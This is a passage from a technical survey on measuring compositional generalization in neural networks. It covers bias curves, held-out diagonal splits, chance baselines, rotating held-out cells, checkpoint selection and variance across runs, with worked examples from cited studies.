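- best harmonic mean, the highest value of 2SU/(S + U) on the curve, where S and U are the seen and unseen accuracies at the same bias;
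- the area under the curve.

The harmonic mean is high only if both accuracies are high. Accuracies of 70% and 10% give 17.5%, while 40% and 40% give 40%. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) criticizes the harmonic mean at a single fixed bias, because methods differ in how strongly they favour seen classes, and uses the area instead. *MSCI* (2025) also treats the area as the core measure.

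Best unseen accuracy in effect tests only whether a model can choose the right label from among the unseen ones. Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, explain that the bias shifts the scores of all unseen labels equally, so it can't change their order. On C-GQA, a collection of everyday photographs, a bias that rules out all seen pairs still leaves 922 wrong unseen labels competing with the right one. In a 3×3 grid with one diagonal held out, it would leave only two, and recognizing a single factor would again be enough to pick the right label.

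The size of the answer set also affects the area. Liu and colleagues' method reached an area of 17.3% on C-GQA in the closed-world test, but 4.4% when all 278,362 pairs were allowed as answers. On a collection of shoe photographs with far fewer possible pairs, the area fell only from 45.5% to 35.4%.

Some researchers reject the bias. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors* (2022) leaves it out of the main results on the grounds that adjusting it violates the assumption that the unseen combinations are unknown. Ahn and colleagues add that the usual procedure uses the test labels to pick the bias, which inflates unseen accuracy. By default they allow every pair and use no bias, which can widen the gap between methods. C2C and a method by Jung and colleagues had nearly the same best harmonic mean in the closed-world test (42.8% and 42.6%). With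 all pairs allowed and no bias, their harmonic means were 36.5% and 33.2%.

The curve shows how accurate a model could be if someone corrected the overall level of its scores. A model that needs this correction doesn't generalize systematically by Li's definition, which requires the model's own answer to be right. The main result of a diagonal test should therefore be accuracy with all combinations allowed and no bias added. The curve can then show whether low accuracy comes from a general preference for seen answers.

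### Shared and separate networks

Li studies this preference. In the main experiment, which trains on diagonals 0 to 4, the fully connected networks receive the garment-and-digit pictures. Convolutional networks, ResNets and Vision Transformers receive colour photographs of animals and vehicles averaged with pictures of clothing. LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) and transformers receive two news stories joined end to end and predict the topic of each.

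Every network has one output per factor, and Li varies how many hidden layers the two outputs share, from all of them to none. When they share none, the outputs come from two separate networks. Each still receives the whole input, so the network that classifies the digit can also use the garment.

The hypothesis is that shared layers encourage a network to reuse internal functions. If the network has already learned to tell two groups of inputs apart for the first output, training can reuse that boundary for the second output instead of learning a new one. Fewer boundaries divide the input space into fewer regions, so there are fewer places where a new combination of outputs could appear. Li compares this to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the label of the most similar training example and so cannot output an unseen combination.

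The formal version is a theorem with two assumptions:

1. The trained model is correct on all training inputs.
2. Training favours model f over model g, or at least doesn't favour g, if any two inputs that get the same answer from g also get the same answer from f.

Suppose a model g gives some inputs a combination that it never gives to a training input. We can build a model f that replaces all such answers with a single answer that g does give to a training input, and otherwise matches g. Inputs with equal answers under g still have equal answers under f, so training favours f. By this argument, the trained model gives every possible input an answer that it also gives to some training input. Since it is correct on the training inputs, it only gives seen combinations and gets every test input wrong.

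The conclusion rests almost entirely on the second assumption, which comes close to stating that training avoids new outputs and doesn't mention shared layers. Taken literally, the theorem predicts 0% on unseen combinations for every network, but none of the networks in the main experiment scored 0%. Li accepts that the assumptions may not hold strictly and treats the conclusion as a tendency. The experiments test a weaker claim, that networks with more shared layers output fewer unseen combinations.

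### Li's three measures

Li reports three accuracies. Write f(x) for the network's answer to input x, y for the correct answer, and U for the set of all unseen combinations:

- **test sample accuracy** is the share of test inputs with f(x) = y, which is ordinary exact-match accuracy;
- **test set accuracy** is the share of test inputs with f(x) in U, so any unseen combination counts, right or wrong;
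- **random set accuracy** is the share of random inputs with f(x) in U.

For pictures, a random input is noise with each pixel value drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, the same range as in real pictures. For text, it is two random-length strings of random words. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs.

| Network | Correct on test inputs: separate | shared | Any unseen answer on test inputs: separate | shared | Any unseen answer on random inputs: separate | shared |
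|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 41.6 | 9.2 | 47.1 | 10.2 | 36.9 | 7.1 |
| convolutional | 41.6 | 21.3 | 61.3 | 30.6 | 81.4 | 41.4 |
| ResNet | 41.8 | 8.3 | 59.4 | 11.8 | 74.1 | 17.9 |
| Vision Transformer | 29.3 | 3.8 | 40.2 | 5.6 | 79.2 | 27.9 |
| LSTM | 26.0 | 21.6 | 41.1 | 29.2 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| transformer | 28.4 | 22.1 | 48.6 | 33.9 | 45.1 | 16.4 |

The separate networks score higher on all three measures in every row. But only the first is the rate of correct answers, and its chance level is much lower than that of the other two. A model that guesses uniformly among all hundred combinations picks the correct one 1% of the time. It picks an unseen combination 50% of the time, because half of the grid is unseen. In general, the chance level for the second and third measures is the share of combinations held out of training.

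| Split of the ten-by-ten grid | Unseen combinations | Chance of the correct answer | Chance of any unseen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| five diagonals held out | 50 | 1% | 50% |
| five-by-five block held out | 25 | 1% | 25% |
| one row cut to a single cell | 9 | 1% | 9% |

So the convolutional network's 81.4% on random inputs is well above chance, but the 41.4% with shared layers and the separate fully connected networks' 36.9% are both below it. If only one diagonal were held out, 36.9% would instead be nearly four times the chance level.

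Even guessing is only one possible baseline. A model might recognize the garment perfectly and do something cruder with the digit:

| Strategy on the test inputs | Average per-factor accuracy | Correct combination | Any unseen combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess both factors | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| recognize the garment, guess among all ten digits | 55% | 10% | 50% |
| recognize the garment, guess among the digits seen with it | 50% | 0% | 0% |
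| recognize both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gaps in the training data encourage the third strategy, which is why the second measure is worth reporting. The shared fully connected network output an unseen combination for only 10.2% of the test inputs, and the shared Vision Transformer for only 5.6%. A network that was merely bad at recognizing digits, with errors spread evenly over all ten, would do so for about 50%, so these networks must have been avoiding the unseen combinations.

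Dividing the first measure by the second shows how often an unseen answer was the right one. For the convolutional network, this is 41.6/61.3, or 68%, with separate networks and 21.3/30.6, or 70%, with shared layers. For the fully connected network it is 88% and 90%, and for the ResNet it is 70% in both setups. In these three cases, sharing layers mainly changed how often the networks gave an unseen answer and hardly changed how often those answers were right. This supports Li's hypothesis better than the drop in accuracy alone does.

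The comparison still has a weakness, because the networks differ in their number of connections as well as in sharing. Where feasible, Li keeps the total number of units in each layer the same, so each separate network has layers of half the width. Together, two fully connected layers of half the width have half as many connections to the layers before them as one full-width layer has.

Ahn and colleagues use a close relative of the second measure, which they call False Seen Prediction. It is the share of errors on unseen combinations in which the model answers with a seen one. From Li's figures, we can calculate it as

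(1 − test set accuracy) / (1 − test sample accuracy).

For the convolutional network, that gives 66% with separate networks and 88% with shared layers, while even guessing would give about 51%. C2C's figure on everyday videos rose from 53% to 63% during training. Both values are far above chance, because under 13% of all possible pairs in that data set are seen.

### Why noise has no right answer

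The third measure replaces the real test inputs with noise, which is meant to sample the whole space of inputs. Li does this because a network might learn factors other than the intended ones, and then the inputs it maps to unseen combinations might not be the test inputs.

A picture of noise shows neither a garment nor a digit, so no answer to it is correct. The measure called "accuracy" is how often the network's answer happens to lie in the unseen part of the grid, so the name is misleading.

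A network that ignores its input has learned nothing about garments or digits. It would score 100% if it always answered "garment 3, digit 9", because that combination is unseen, but 0% if it always answered "garment 3, digit 4", which is a seen combination.

Real networks often give the same answer to almost all noise inputs. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave a million noise images to a network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and it classified most of them as 8. They also gave a million faintly structured patterns to networks trained on a thousand kinds of objects. Two of these networks put every pattern into a single class, but another used 461 classes.

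Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs become less like the training data, they produce weaker signals in a network's later layers, and the output depends more on the bias terms. These terms tend to produce the best constant guess, which for a classifier is the label frequencies in the training data. Kang and colleagues found this pattern on eight data sets, with exceptions such as inputs designed to fool the network.

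In an even diagonal design, all garments are equally common, and so are all digits. Every constant guess is therefore equally good, and small chance differences in training can decide which one the model gives.

The other splits have no such tie. When garment 9 occurs in a single training cell, all nine unseen combinations contain it, but a network that answers according to training frequencies will almost never output "garment 9". Li's networks scored 0.0% on random inputs with this split, whether or not they shared layers. Yet the separate networks got 20.9% of the real test inputs right, so a score of zero on random inputs doesn't mean that a network can't output unseen combinations. With the five-by-five block held out, where the unseen combinations contain only the less common values, the scores on random inputs were 9.7% and 1.5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

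In the main experiment, the answers to noise can't have been completely constant. If they had been, each run would have scored 0% or 100%, and an average near 80% would have come with a standard deviation of about 40 points. The standard deviation for the separate convolutional networks was 4.0 points. But on one collection of object photographs, Li's separate networks averaged 36.6% with a standard deviation of 30.6 points, which suggests that a few answers dominated in each run.

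The choice of image collections may also matter a lot. With separate networks, the three kinds of network given colour photographs mixed with clothing scored 81.4%, 74.1% and 79.2% on noise, while the fully connected ones, given clothing mixed with digits, scored 36.9%. Perhaps most networks assign noise to some classes more than others, and in the first pair of collections those classes happen to form unseen combinations. Training on diagonals 5 to 9 instead would be an easy way to check this. If the outputs for noise stayed the same, 81.4% would become 18.6%.

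The measure is still useful for comparing networks on the same split and images. If a network gives unseen answers to noise, its output format and training haven't ruled those answers out. Sharing layers lowered the score in all six rows of the table, which fits the claim that sharing makes unseen outputs rarer. Averaging over several choices of diagonals would strengthen this evidence, because an answer the network gives often would then count as unseen in some runs and seen in others.

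The measure can't predict correctness. The separate fully connected, convolutional and ResNet networks were 41.6% to 41.8% accurate on the test inputs, although their scores on noise ranged from 36.9% to 81.4%.

### The missing in-distribution score

Li's tables don't include accuracy on new inputs that show seen combinations, so we can't tell why the separate convolutional networks scored 41.6% on the test. If they got 95% of inputs with seen combinations right, most of their errors on the test come from the new combinations, but if they got only 50% right, most come from the difficulty of recognizing two pictures laid on top of each other. We also can't tell whether the Vision Transformer scored below the convolutional network because it recombined values less well or because it recognized the pictures less well.

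The problem is worse on three collections of natural photographs that Li also used. Each of the two outputs stands for three yes-or-no attributes, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 combinations and the chance level is 1.6%. The separate networks got 1.6% to 2.5% of the test inputs right, and the shared ones got 0.6% to 1.1%. With scores this close to chance, it isn't clear that the networks could recognize the attributes in new photographs at all.

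## Comparing seen with unseen combinations fairly

The gap is a model's accuracy on seen combinations minus its accuracy on unseen ones, in percentage points. The accuracy on seen combinations should come from an in-distribution test. If a model gets 95% of new pictures of seen combinations right and 70% of new pictures of unseen ones, the gap is 25 points.

That 25-point difference could have causes other than the combinations being new. The unseen combinations may be harder to recognize or contain rarer values, and the accuracy scale can enlarge or shrink the difference.

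### What else the gap contains

Some combinations are hard whether or not the model has seen them. On a white background, a thin pale yellow ring nearly disappears, although a pale yellow square and a dark ring are both easy to see. A diagonal design makes every colour and every shape equally common in training and test, but it can't balance difficulty that is specific to one combination. If that combination lies on the held-out diagonal, the gap between seen and unseen combinations grows.

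Other designs also leave the values unbalanced. In Li's split with one nearly empty row, all nine unseen combinations contain garment 9, which occurs in only one of the 91 training cells. Suppose a network always gets the digit right and recognizes garment 9 60% of the time and every other garment 95% of the time, regardless of the digit. Its accuracy is then 94.6% on seen combinations and 60% on unseen ones. This gap of almost 35 points arises even though the network recognizes each garment equally well in seen and unseen combinations.

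The same gap can also mean different things at different levels of accuracy. A fall from 99% to 95% multiplies the errors by five, while a fall from 60% to 56% increases them by only a tenth. Easy pictures can keep accuracy near 100% and hide a weakness that blurred ones would reveal. Accuracy that is already near chance has little room to fall.

*CREPE* (2022) gives an example of this floor effect. It tests models that match pictures with captions and measures how often they rank the right caption first. This rate fell from seen to unseen combinations by 2 to 4 points for models trained on two smaller collections of pictures, and by up to 6 points for models trained on LAION-400M, the largest collection. The models with the smaller drops also performed much worse overall, so *CREPE* warns that their small drops may reflect poor performance rather than better generalization.

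Exact-match accuracy adds another complication, because errors on different factors multiply. Suppose a model names colour and shape, and its errors on the two are independent:

| Combinations | Colour right | Shape right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| seen | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| unseen | 95% | 60% | 57% |

Accuracy on both factors together is 33 points lower for unseen combinations than for seen ones, and shape causes the whole gap. Dividing unseen accuracy by seen accuracy gives a ratio of 1 for colour and 0.63 for shape. The ratio for both factors together is also 0.63, the product of the two.

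With more factors, small losses in accuracy on each one add up to a large gap in exact-match accuracy. If a model names five factors and its accuracy on each falls from 98% to 95%, exact-match accuracy falls from 90% to 77%. A 13-point gap on five factors can reflect a smaller loss per factor than a 10-point gap on two.

When errors on the two factors aren't independent, the separate ratios don't multiply to the ratio for both factors together. For the simpler of the two video models in the previous section, the ratio for both together is 0.15, but the ratios for action (0.55) and object (0.77) multiply to 0.43. The remaining multiplier of 0.36 reflects how rarely the model got both right in the same video when the combination was new.

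### A gap that pointed the wrong way

Unequal difficulty can even make unseen combinations look easier than seen ones. This happened in *PĀŅINI*, where Debnath and Roy Choudhury (2026) describe robot skills with a grammar, a set of rules for joining steps such as approaching, grasping, lifting and placing an object. They trained a transformer on 600 sequences of steps to predict the robot's movements, then tested it on fresh sequences, some with familiar orderings and some with new ones.

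Averaged over five training runs, the mean squared error was 0.061 on the familiar orderings and 0.012 on the new ones. The new orderings had the lower error in every run.

Debnath and Roy Choudhury first checked whether the new sequences were shorter, which would give errors less chance to build up. The familiar sequences had three, four or five steps, and the new ones had four or eight. At four steps, the only length in both sets, the error was 0.171 on familiar orderings and 0.012 on new ones, so length couldn't explain the result.

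The cause was tool turning, which was part of every familiar four-step sequence and none of the new ones. Turning is much harder to predict than the other movements because the program picks its axis at random for each scene, while the other movements follow from where the objects are. In a breakdown of 100 test sequences, the error was 0.181 for those with a tool turn and 0.001 for those without.

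Excluding sequences with tool turns makes the comparison fairer. The error was then about 0.001 on familiar orderings and 0.012 on new ones, roughly twelve times higher. Tool turns are hard for the model, and their presence in the familiar set had hidden its trouble with new orderings. Debnath and Roy Choudhury recommend including a sequence with a tool turn in the held-out set too.

In their second test, on the shapes of robot bodies, the error was higher on new bodies (0.043) than on familiar ones (0.0002), as expected. But the training bodies had three to six legs with one or two segments each, while the new ones had seven or eight legs with three segments each. Those leg and segment counts were absent from training, so the gap measures extrapolation.

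Tool turns stood out because the grammar labels every step. If nobody tracks the property that makes some cells hard, such as a poor camera angle, a breakdown by labels won't find it. It is safer to design the comparison so that the difficulty of each cell cancels out.

### Rotating the held-out diagonal

One way to do this is to train several models, each with a different diagonal held out, so that every cell is held out once. The table shows made-up accuracies for the three-by-three grid. Accuracy on each diagonal is 20 points lower when that diagonal is held out, and accuracy on diagonal 2 is 12 points lower than on the others whether or not the model was trained on it.

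| Held-out diagonal | Accuracy on diagonal 0 | Accuracy on diagonal 1 | Accuracy on diagonal 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 95% | 83% | 14 points |
| 1 | 95% | 75% | 83% | 14 points |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 63% | 32 points |

An experimenter who trained only one of these models would report a gap of 14 or 32 points, and both are wrong. Averaged over all the models, the gap is 20 points, which is the true drop from seen to unseen combinations. Each column also gives this drop directly, because its results are for the same pictures with their combinations seen and unseen. For diagonal 2, the drop is 83% minus 63%.

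On a ten-by-ten grid with one diagonal held out, a full rotation takes ten models. With five held out, two models are enough, one trained on diagonals 0 to 4 and the other on diagonals 5 to 9. Li's main experiment would therefore need only one more training set for each kind of network. If the number of held-out diagonals on an n-by-n grid doesn't divide n evenly, the experimenter can use all n rotations to hold out every diagonal equally often.

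Rotating which combinations are held out does not change how well the training set connects the factor values or how strongly the factors depend on each other. The drop in performance on unseen combinations therefore still includes the effect of whatever the model learned from the empty cells. This effect comes from the hold-out rather than from differences in difficulty between combinations.

### The same test under two training sets

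A full rotation is often too expensive, but the same idea works with two models. Train model A on diagonals 0 to 4 and model B on diagonals 1 to 5, with the same number of pictures, and test both on diagonals 0 and 5. Model A has seen diagonal 0 but not diagonal 5, and model B has seen diagonal 5 but not diagonal 0. The cost of being unseen is the average of two differences:

- A's accuracy on diagonal 0 minus B's accuracy on diagonal 0;
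- B's accuracy on diagonal 5 minus A's accuracy on diagonal 5.

Each difference uses a single set of pictures, so the difficulty of the pictures cancels out. The training sets are the same size and share four diagonals.

Natural data rarely allow such a neat exchange. *SPOR* (Xu and Wang, 2024) builds an approximate version for language models that turn lists of facts into text. For example, given the facts that Bill Oddie starred in *Bananaman* and was born in Lancashire, the model has to write a sentence that includes both.

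The comparison uses one test set and two training sets, both of which contain every fact that the test uses. In the first training set, called Atom, two facts that occur together in a test input never occur together in a training example. To build the second, called Combination, a program starts from Atom and swaps in examples that do contain such pairs. It makes a swap only if the total number of test facts stays the same and their frequencies stay close to those in Atom, with an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

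Xu and Wang used two datasets, WebNLG, which covers many subjects, and E2E, which describes restaurants. They fine-tuned six pretrained models on each training set, with three runs per model. They scored the generated text with PARENT, which measures how well it matches both the input facts and texts written by people.

| Model | WebNLG, Atom | WebNLG, Combination | E2E, Atom | E2E, Combination |
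|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 66.14 | 66.54 | 49.19 | 52.76 |
| BART-large | 64.44 | 64.80 | 50.49 | 52.63 |
| GPT-2-large | 63.98 | 64.93 | 51.82 | 52.95 |
| T5-11b | 68.93 | 69.07 | 53.78 | 54.72 |
| Mistral-7b | 66.87 | 67.09 | 53.06 | 54.22 |
| Llama-2-13b | 65.87 | 66.18 | 51.28 | 53.35 |

Every model scored lower after training on Atom, by 0.1 to 1.0 points on WebNLG and 0.9 to 3.6 points on E2E. Xu and Wang attribute these differences to whether the model had seen the combinations, because the two training sets match in the number and frequency of the test facts.

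The match is not complete, however, because the Atom training sets are larger, with 4,717 examples to Combination's 3,256 on WebNLG and 3,351 to 1,390 on E2E. Since every model trained for ten passes through its data, the Atom models also took more training steps, which may have helped them and made the gap look smaller.

The examples in Combination are also longer, averaging 2.5 facts instead of 2.0 on WebNLG and 5.1 instead of 4.0 on E2E. If the test inputs are long too, this gave the Combination models more relevant training and made the gap look larger. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the scores alone don't show which is stronger. Neither problem arises on a grid that the experimenter can fill freely.

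### Dividing by a reference score

When a model generates pictures or other data, a second model often has to judge whether the result matches the request. This judge may do worse on new combinations, so a lower score on them may come from the judge's errors rather than the generator's.

Lan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ConTSG-Bench*, face this problem with models that generate time series, such as heart recordings or weather measurements, from a list of properties. Their judge looks at a generated series and has to pick the right description from a pool. They also give the judge the real series for the same description, and divide one accuracy by the other:

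normalized accuracy = accuracy on generated series / accuracy on real series

Suppose the judge picks the right description for 72% of generated series with seen combinations of properties and 45% of those with unseen combinations, a raw gap of 27 points. If it also picks correctly for 90% of real series with seen combinations but only 60% of those with unseen ones, dividing generated accuracy by real accuracy gives normalized accuracies of 0.80 and 0.75. Most of the raw gap then comes from the judge being less accurate on unseen combinations, even when the series are real.

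Division alone doesn't correct for guessing. If the pool has ten descriptions, a generator that ignores its instructions gets about 10% right in both cases. Its normalized accuracy is 0.11 on familiar properties and 0.17 on unfamiliar combinations, so it seems to do better on the unfamiliar ones. Subtracting the chance level first removes this effect:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (reference accuracy − chance)

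The useless generator now scores 0 in both cases, and the other scores 0.78 and 0.70. Lan and colleagues use a score of this form in another experiment to measure how well generated data can replace real data for training a classifier. The correction becomes unreliable if the reference accuracy is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

For a classifier on a grid, the reference can be a model trained on all cells with the same total number of pictures. If that model gets only 80% of the held-out pictures right, we shouldn't expect a model that has never seen their combinations to reach 95%.

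Absolute accuracy still matters when there is a reference. Lan and colleagues compared the fifth of test requests closest to the training combinations with the fifth farthest from them. VerbalTS, one of the strongest generators, lost more accuracy between the two groups than weaker generators did, but it was still more accurate on the far group than they were on the near group. TimeVQVAE lost little or nothing, which Lan and colleagues attribute to its weak response to any request. Ranking the generators by this loss alone would have put TimeVQVAE ahead of VerbalTS.

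### The gap in questions about pictures

*Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the gap. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a picture. The study's pictures are computer-generated scenes of objects that differ in size (2 values), material (2), shape (3) and colour (8).

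Berlot-Attwell and colleagues chose 29 pairs of values, such as "rubber cylinder" or "large cyan", and built a separate training set of 560,000 questions for each. They removed each pair from both the pictures and the questions in its training set. An earlier benchmark of this kind restricted only the pictures, so the words for a held-out combination could still appear in training questions.

Each pair has four test sets:

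- ordinary scenes and questions without the held-out pair;
- ordinary scenes that contain the pair, with questions that mention it;
- pictures of a single object, with questions about seen pairs of the same two factors;
- pictures of a single object, with questions about the held-out pair.

The questions in the single-object tests, such as "Are there any rubber cylinders?", are only about whether the object matches a description. This separates recognizing the combination from reasoning about a crowded scene. The pictures for the held-out pair of values come in groups of four with the same question, object position and lighting. One picture shows an object with both values, and in the other three the object differs in the first value, the second value or both.

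The main model was LXMERT, a transformer for pictures and text. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained version and trained another from random weights, with three runs per pair. The table gives the gap in percentage points on ordinary scenes for the version trained from random weights. The researchers subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are the reverse of those here.

| Factors of the held-out pair | Cells in their grid | Pairs tested | 25,000 training questions | 200,000 | 560,000 |
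|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| size and material | 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| shape with size or material | 6 | 10 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| colour with size or material | 16 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| colour and shape | 24 | 5 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

More training questions raised accuracy on both seen and unseen combinations, but the gap between them, averaged over all pairs, levelled off at 5 to 6 points. The gap was much smaller for factors with more values, even though each combination then had fewer training examples. The pretrained version showed the same pattern, with gaps ranging from 13.3 points down to 0.5 on the largest training sets.

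The column for 25,000 questions clearly shows the floor effect. The gaps are close to zero because the models did poorly even on seen combinations, with 48 to 54% accuracy. With 560,000 questions, accuracy on seen combinations was 95 to 97%, and the gap for size and material grew from 2.4 to 13.8 points.

#### Is it the number of cells or the kind of factor?

In the table, the number of cells always changes together with the factors, so the differences in the gap could instead arise because colour is easier to combine than material. To check this, the researchers used only colour and shape and trained on 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations of them. The gap was again larger with fewer combinations, which supports the explanation that the number of cells affects the gap, at least for colour and shape.

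The two tests on ordinary scenes also differ in that every question in the unseen test mentions the held-out pair, while questions in the seen test don't have to. If questions that mention a particular pair are harder, this would add to the gap. The effect is probably small, because the tests for pairs of colour and shape used the same filter and had a gap of under one point.

The 29 training sets would also allow a stricter check. The model trained without rubber cylinders can be tested on the same questions as the 28 models trained without some other pair, all of which had rubber cylinders in their training data. The average accuracy of those 28 models would show how hard the questions are for a model trained on the combination.

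#### When 76% is close to zero

The single-object tests show why the chance level matters. Only one picture in each group of four matches the held-out pair, so a model that always answers "no" scores 75%. On the seen pairs, it scores 66% to 75%, depending on the pair.

With "small rubber" held out, the pretrained LXMERT correctly answered 99.99% of questions about seen pairs and 76.04% of those about the held-out pair. Always answering "no" would give 75% accuracy on the held-out pair. If accuracy is rescaled so that always answering "no" scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1, the model scores (76.04 − 75)/(100 − 75), or 0.04, on the held-out pair and still almost 1 on the seen pairs. By this measure, the model had learned almost nothing that it could use to recognize small rubber objects.

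Other held-out pairs gave very different results. For "purple sphere", the same model got 100% of the questions right.

Both versions of LXMERT may have gained some knowledge of the factors from other data, because they use an object detector that was trained beforehand on other pictures. Pretraining may have exposed the pretrained version to the held-out pairs as well. The researchers also tested Tensor-NMN, which breaks a question into steps and has a separate module for each, on six of the pairs. Its gap was zero for "cyan cylinder" and 15 points for "large rubber", so the pattern isn't limited to one architecture.

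### Choosing the model to test

Researchers usually save several versions of a network, called checkpoints, as it trains. They also try different settings, such as the learning rate. The data they use to choose among the resulting versions affects what the final score means.

#### Choosing on seen combinations

The strictest method is to choose a model by its accuracy on fresh inputs that show seen combinations. The test score then estimates how well the model would do for someone who has no examples of any other combination.

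Accuracy on seen combinations may not distinguish between candidates. In the experiments by Camposampiero and Barbiero, almost every network got close to 100% on seen combinations, but accuracy on unseen ones varied widely. If ten checkpoints all score 100%, the choice among them is partly random. Even so, none of the selection rules Camposampiero and Barbiero tried that were designed to favour generalization to new combinations did better than the ordinary rule.

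#### Choosing on other unseen combinations

The experimenter can also use some unseen combinations to choose a checkpoint and others to test it. On a ten-by-ten grid, one could train on diagonals 0 to 4, choose the checkpoint on diagonals 5 and 6, and test on diagonals 7 to 9. The test score then estimates how well a model would do for someone who can check a few new combinations before using it on the rest.

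*The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) points out that SCAN, COGS and most similar data sets have no such validation set for their generalization splits. It recommends that future data sets include one, possibly with examples easier than those in the test set. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) does a version of this by adding some examples from the broader test distribution to its validation set. The model still trains only on the original training distribution, but model selection now favours checkpoints that generalize.

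If the examples used to choose a checkpoint come from the same cells as the test, those cells have already influenced the choice, even if the pictures are different. A checkpoint that happens to do well on some pictures of red squares will also do well on others.

#### Choosing on the test set

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score, sometimes called oracle selection, gives an upper bound. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60% on unseen combinations, but their scores on one test set vary around this value with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 will score about 65.6% on average, so selection alone adds more than five points.

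Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the unseen combinations (oracle selection) artificially shrinks the reported gap, because the checkpoint wasn't also chosen to do well on seen combinations. Oracle scores are still useful for the narrower question of whether training ever produced a checkpoint that handles the unseen combinations, and a low score is strong evidence that it didn't.

#### Two ways to avoid tuning on the test

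Berlot-Attwell and colleagues deliberately left validation sets out of their benchmark. They chose the settings on the original data set, which includes all combinations, then used the same settings for all 29 held-out pairs. This kept results on unseen pairs from influencing the choice, but the settings may not be ideal for training with a pair missing.

*A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (2020) uses 18 splits of one image collection, three for each of six ratios of seen to unseen combinations. Searching for settings on all 18 would take a lot of computation, so the researchers searched on one split for each of four ratios and reused the settings from one of those searches for the other two ratios. An experimenter who rotates diagonals could similarly choose settings on one rotation and report the gap measured on the others.

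#### Accuracy or loss

Many training programs choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss, the quantity that training reduces. With the usual loss for classifiers, each input contributes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose two checkpoints see three unseen combinations, with two possible answers for each:

| Checkpoint | Probabilities of the three correct answers | Accuracy | Average loss |
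|---|---|---|---|
| earlier | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0% | 0.92 |
| later | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 67% | 1.61 |

The later checkpoint gets two of three right, but one confident mistake gives it the higher loss. *The Devil is in the Detail* finds that lower loss doesn't always mean higher accuracy on generalization splits, and recommends choosing checkpoints by accuracy. Otherwise, a low reported score may reflect stopping early at a poor checkpoint.

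### How many combinations were tested

A test with three held-out cells and 1,000 pictures of each has 3,000 pictures but only three combinations. Adding more pictures of those cells makes the accuracy estimates for them more precise, but doesn't show how the model would do on three others.

If every training run is tested on the same cells, the uncertainty of the average gap has roughly three parts:

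variance ≈ V_cells / m + V_runs / r + V_pictures / N

Here m is the number of held-out cells, r the number of training runs and N the number of test pictures. Each V measures how much results vary between cells, runs or pictures. With m fixed at 3, increasing r and N does not change the first part.

In the data of Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, the gap for LXMERT without pretraining ranged from 4.6 points for "large cylinder" to 14.3 points for "metal cube" across the ten pairs of shape with size or material, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between pairs. Each unseen test has about 15,000 questions, so the random choice of questions shifts the accuracy for one pair by only about half a point either way.

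If we treat the ten pairs as random draws, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap is 9.3 plus or minus 2.2 points. With three pairs and the same spread, it would be plus or minus 7.7 points. Using the number of questions as the sample size, instead of the number of pairs, would make the interval many times too narrow. Even the ten-pair interval may be somewhat too narrow, since pairs such as "rubber cylinder" and "rubber cube" share a value and aren't fully independent.

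Rotation reduces this problem. Once every cell of the grid has been held out, the average no longer depends on which cells were chosen. It is still uncertain how far the result carries over to other values and factors. Camposampiero and Barbiero found that most networks have more trouble with some pairs of factors, such as shape and size, than with others, so a complete rotation on colour and shape may not predict the gap on shape and size.

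#### Failed runs

Results also vary between training runs, as the 80 runs with mixed labels in the previous section showed, and this is easy to miss with only a few runs. The pretrained LXMERT with "gray cube" held out averaged 69.9% accuracy on seen combinations, with a standard deviation of 38.9 points over three runs. Two runs at about 97% and one at about 15% would give these figures. Four other pairs had similar spreads on the largest training sets.

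A failed run also distorts the gap. For "metal cylinder", the averages were 71.8% on seen combinations and 67.1% on unseen ones, a gap of 4.7 points. If two runs went equally well and one failed, the standard deviations imply these results:

| Run | Seen | Unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| each of the two good runs | 97.6% | 89.3% | 8.3 points |
| failed run | 20.1% | 22.5% | −2.5 points |

The failed run cut the average gap almost in half. Without it, the average would describe only runs that succeed, so it is best to show every run and give the average both with and without the failures. Failure should be defined only by accuracy on seen combinations. Otherwise the experimenter could drop runs because they generalized badly.

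#### Varying the training combinations

Results also vary with the choice of training cells. Wold, Simon and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models*, using yes-or-no questions about a network of facts on a fictional university. Each question follows a chain of relations, such as from a teacher to a course to a student. They fixed a test set of unseen chains, divided the remaining chains into five groups, and trained a separate model on each group.

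For two-step chains, the simplest model averaged 53.6%, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points across the five groups. When all chains could appear in training, it scored 98.2%, and repeated runs differed by 0.4 points.

But the fall from 98.2% to 53.6% may not be due to new combinations alone. There are only 23 two-step chains, so each training group has at most five. The data has ten relations, and five chains can cover them all only if none repeats. Some models may therefore have been tested on relations absent from their training questions, which would break the condition that every value must appear in training. With three-step chains, where each group is larger, the same model scored 83.1% in the ordinary test and 74.1% on unseen chains.

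## How results depend on how much was seen

A network's accuracy on unseen combinations depends on its training set. The same kind of network can go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy if the experimenter keeps more diagonals for training, uses more factor values or draws more pictures. Measuring how accuracy changes across training sets is therefore often more informative than reporting a single score.

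### An early curve

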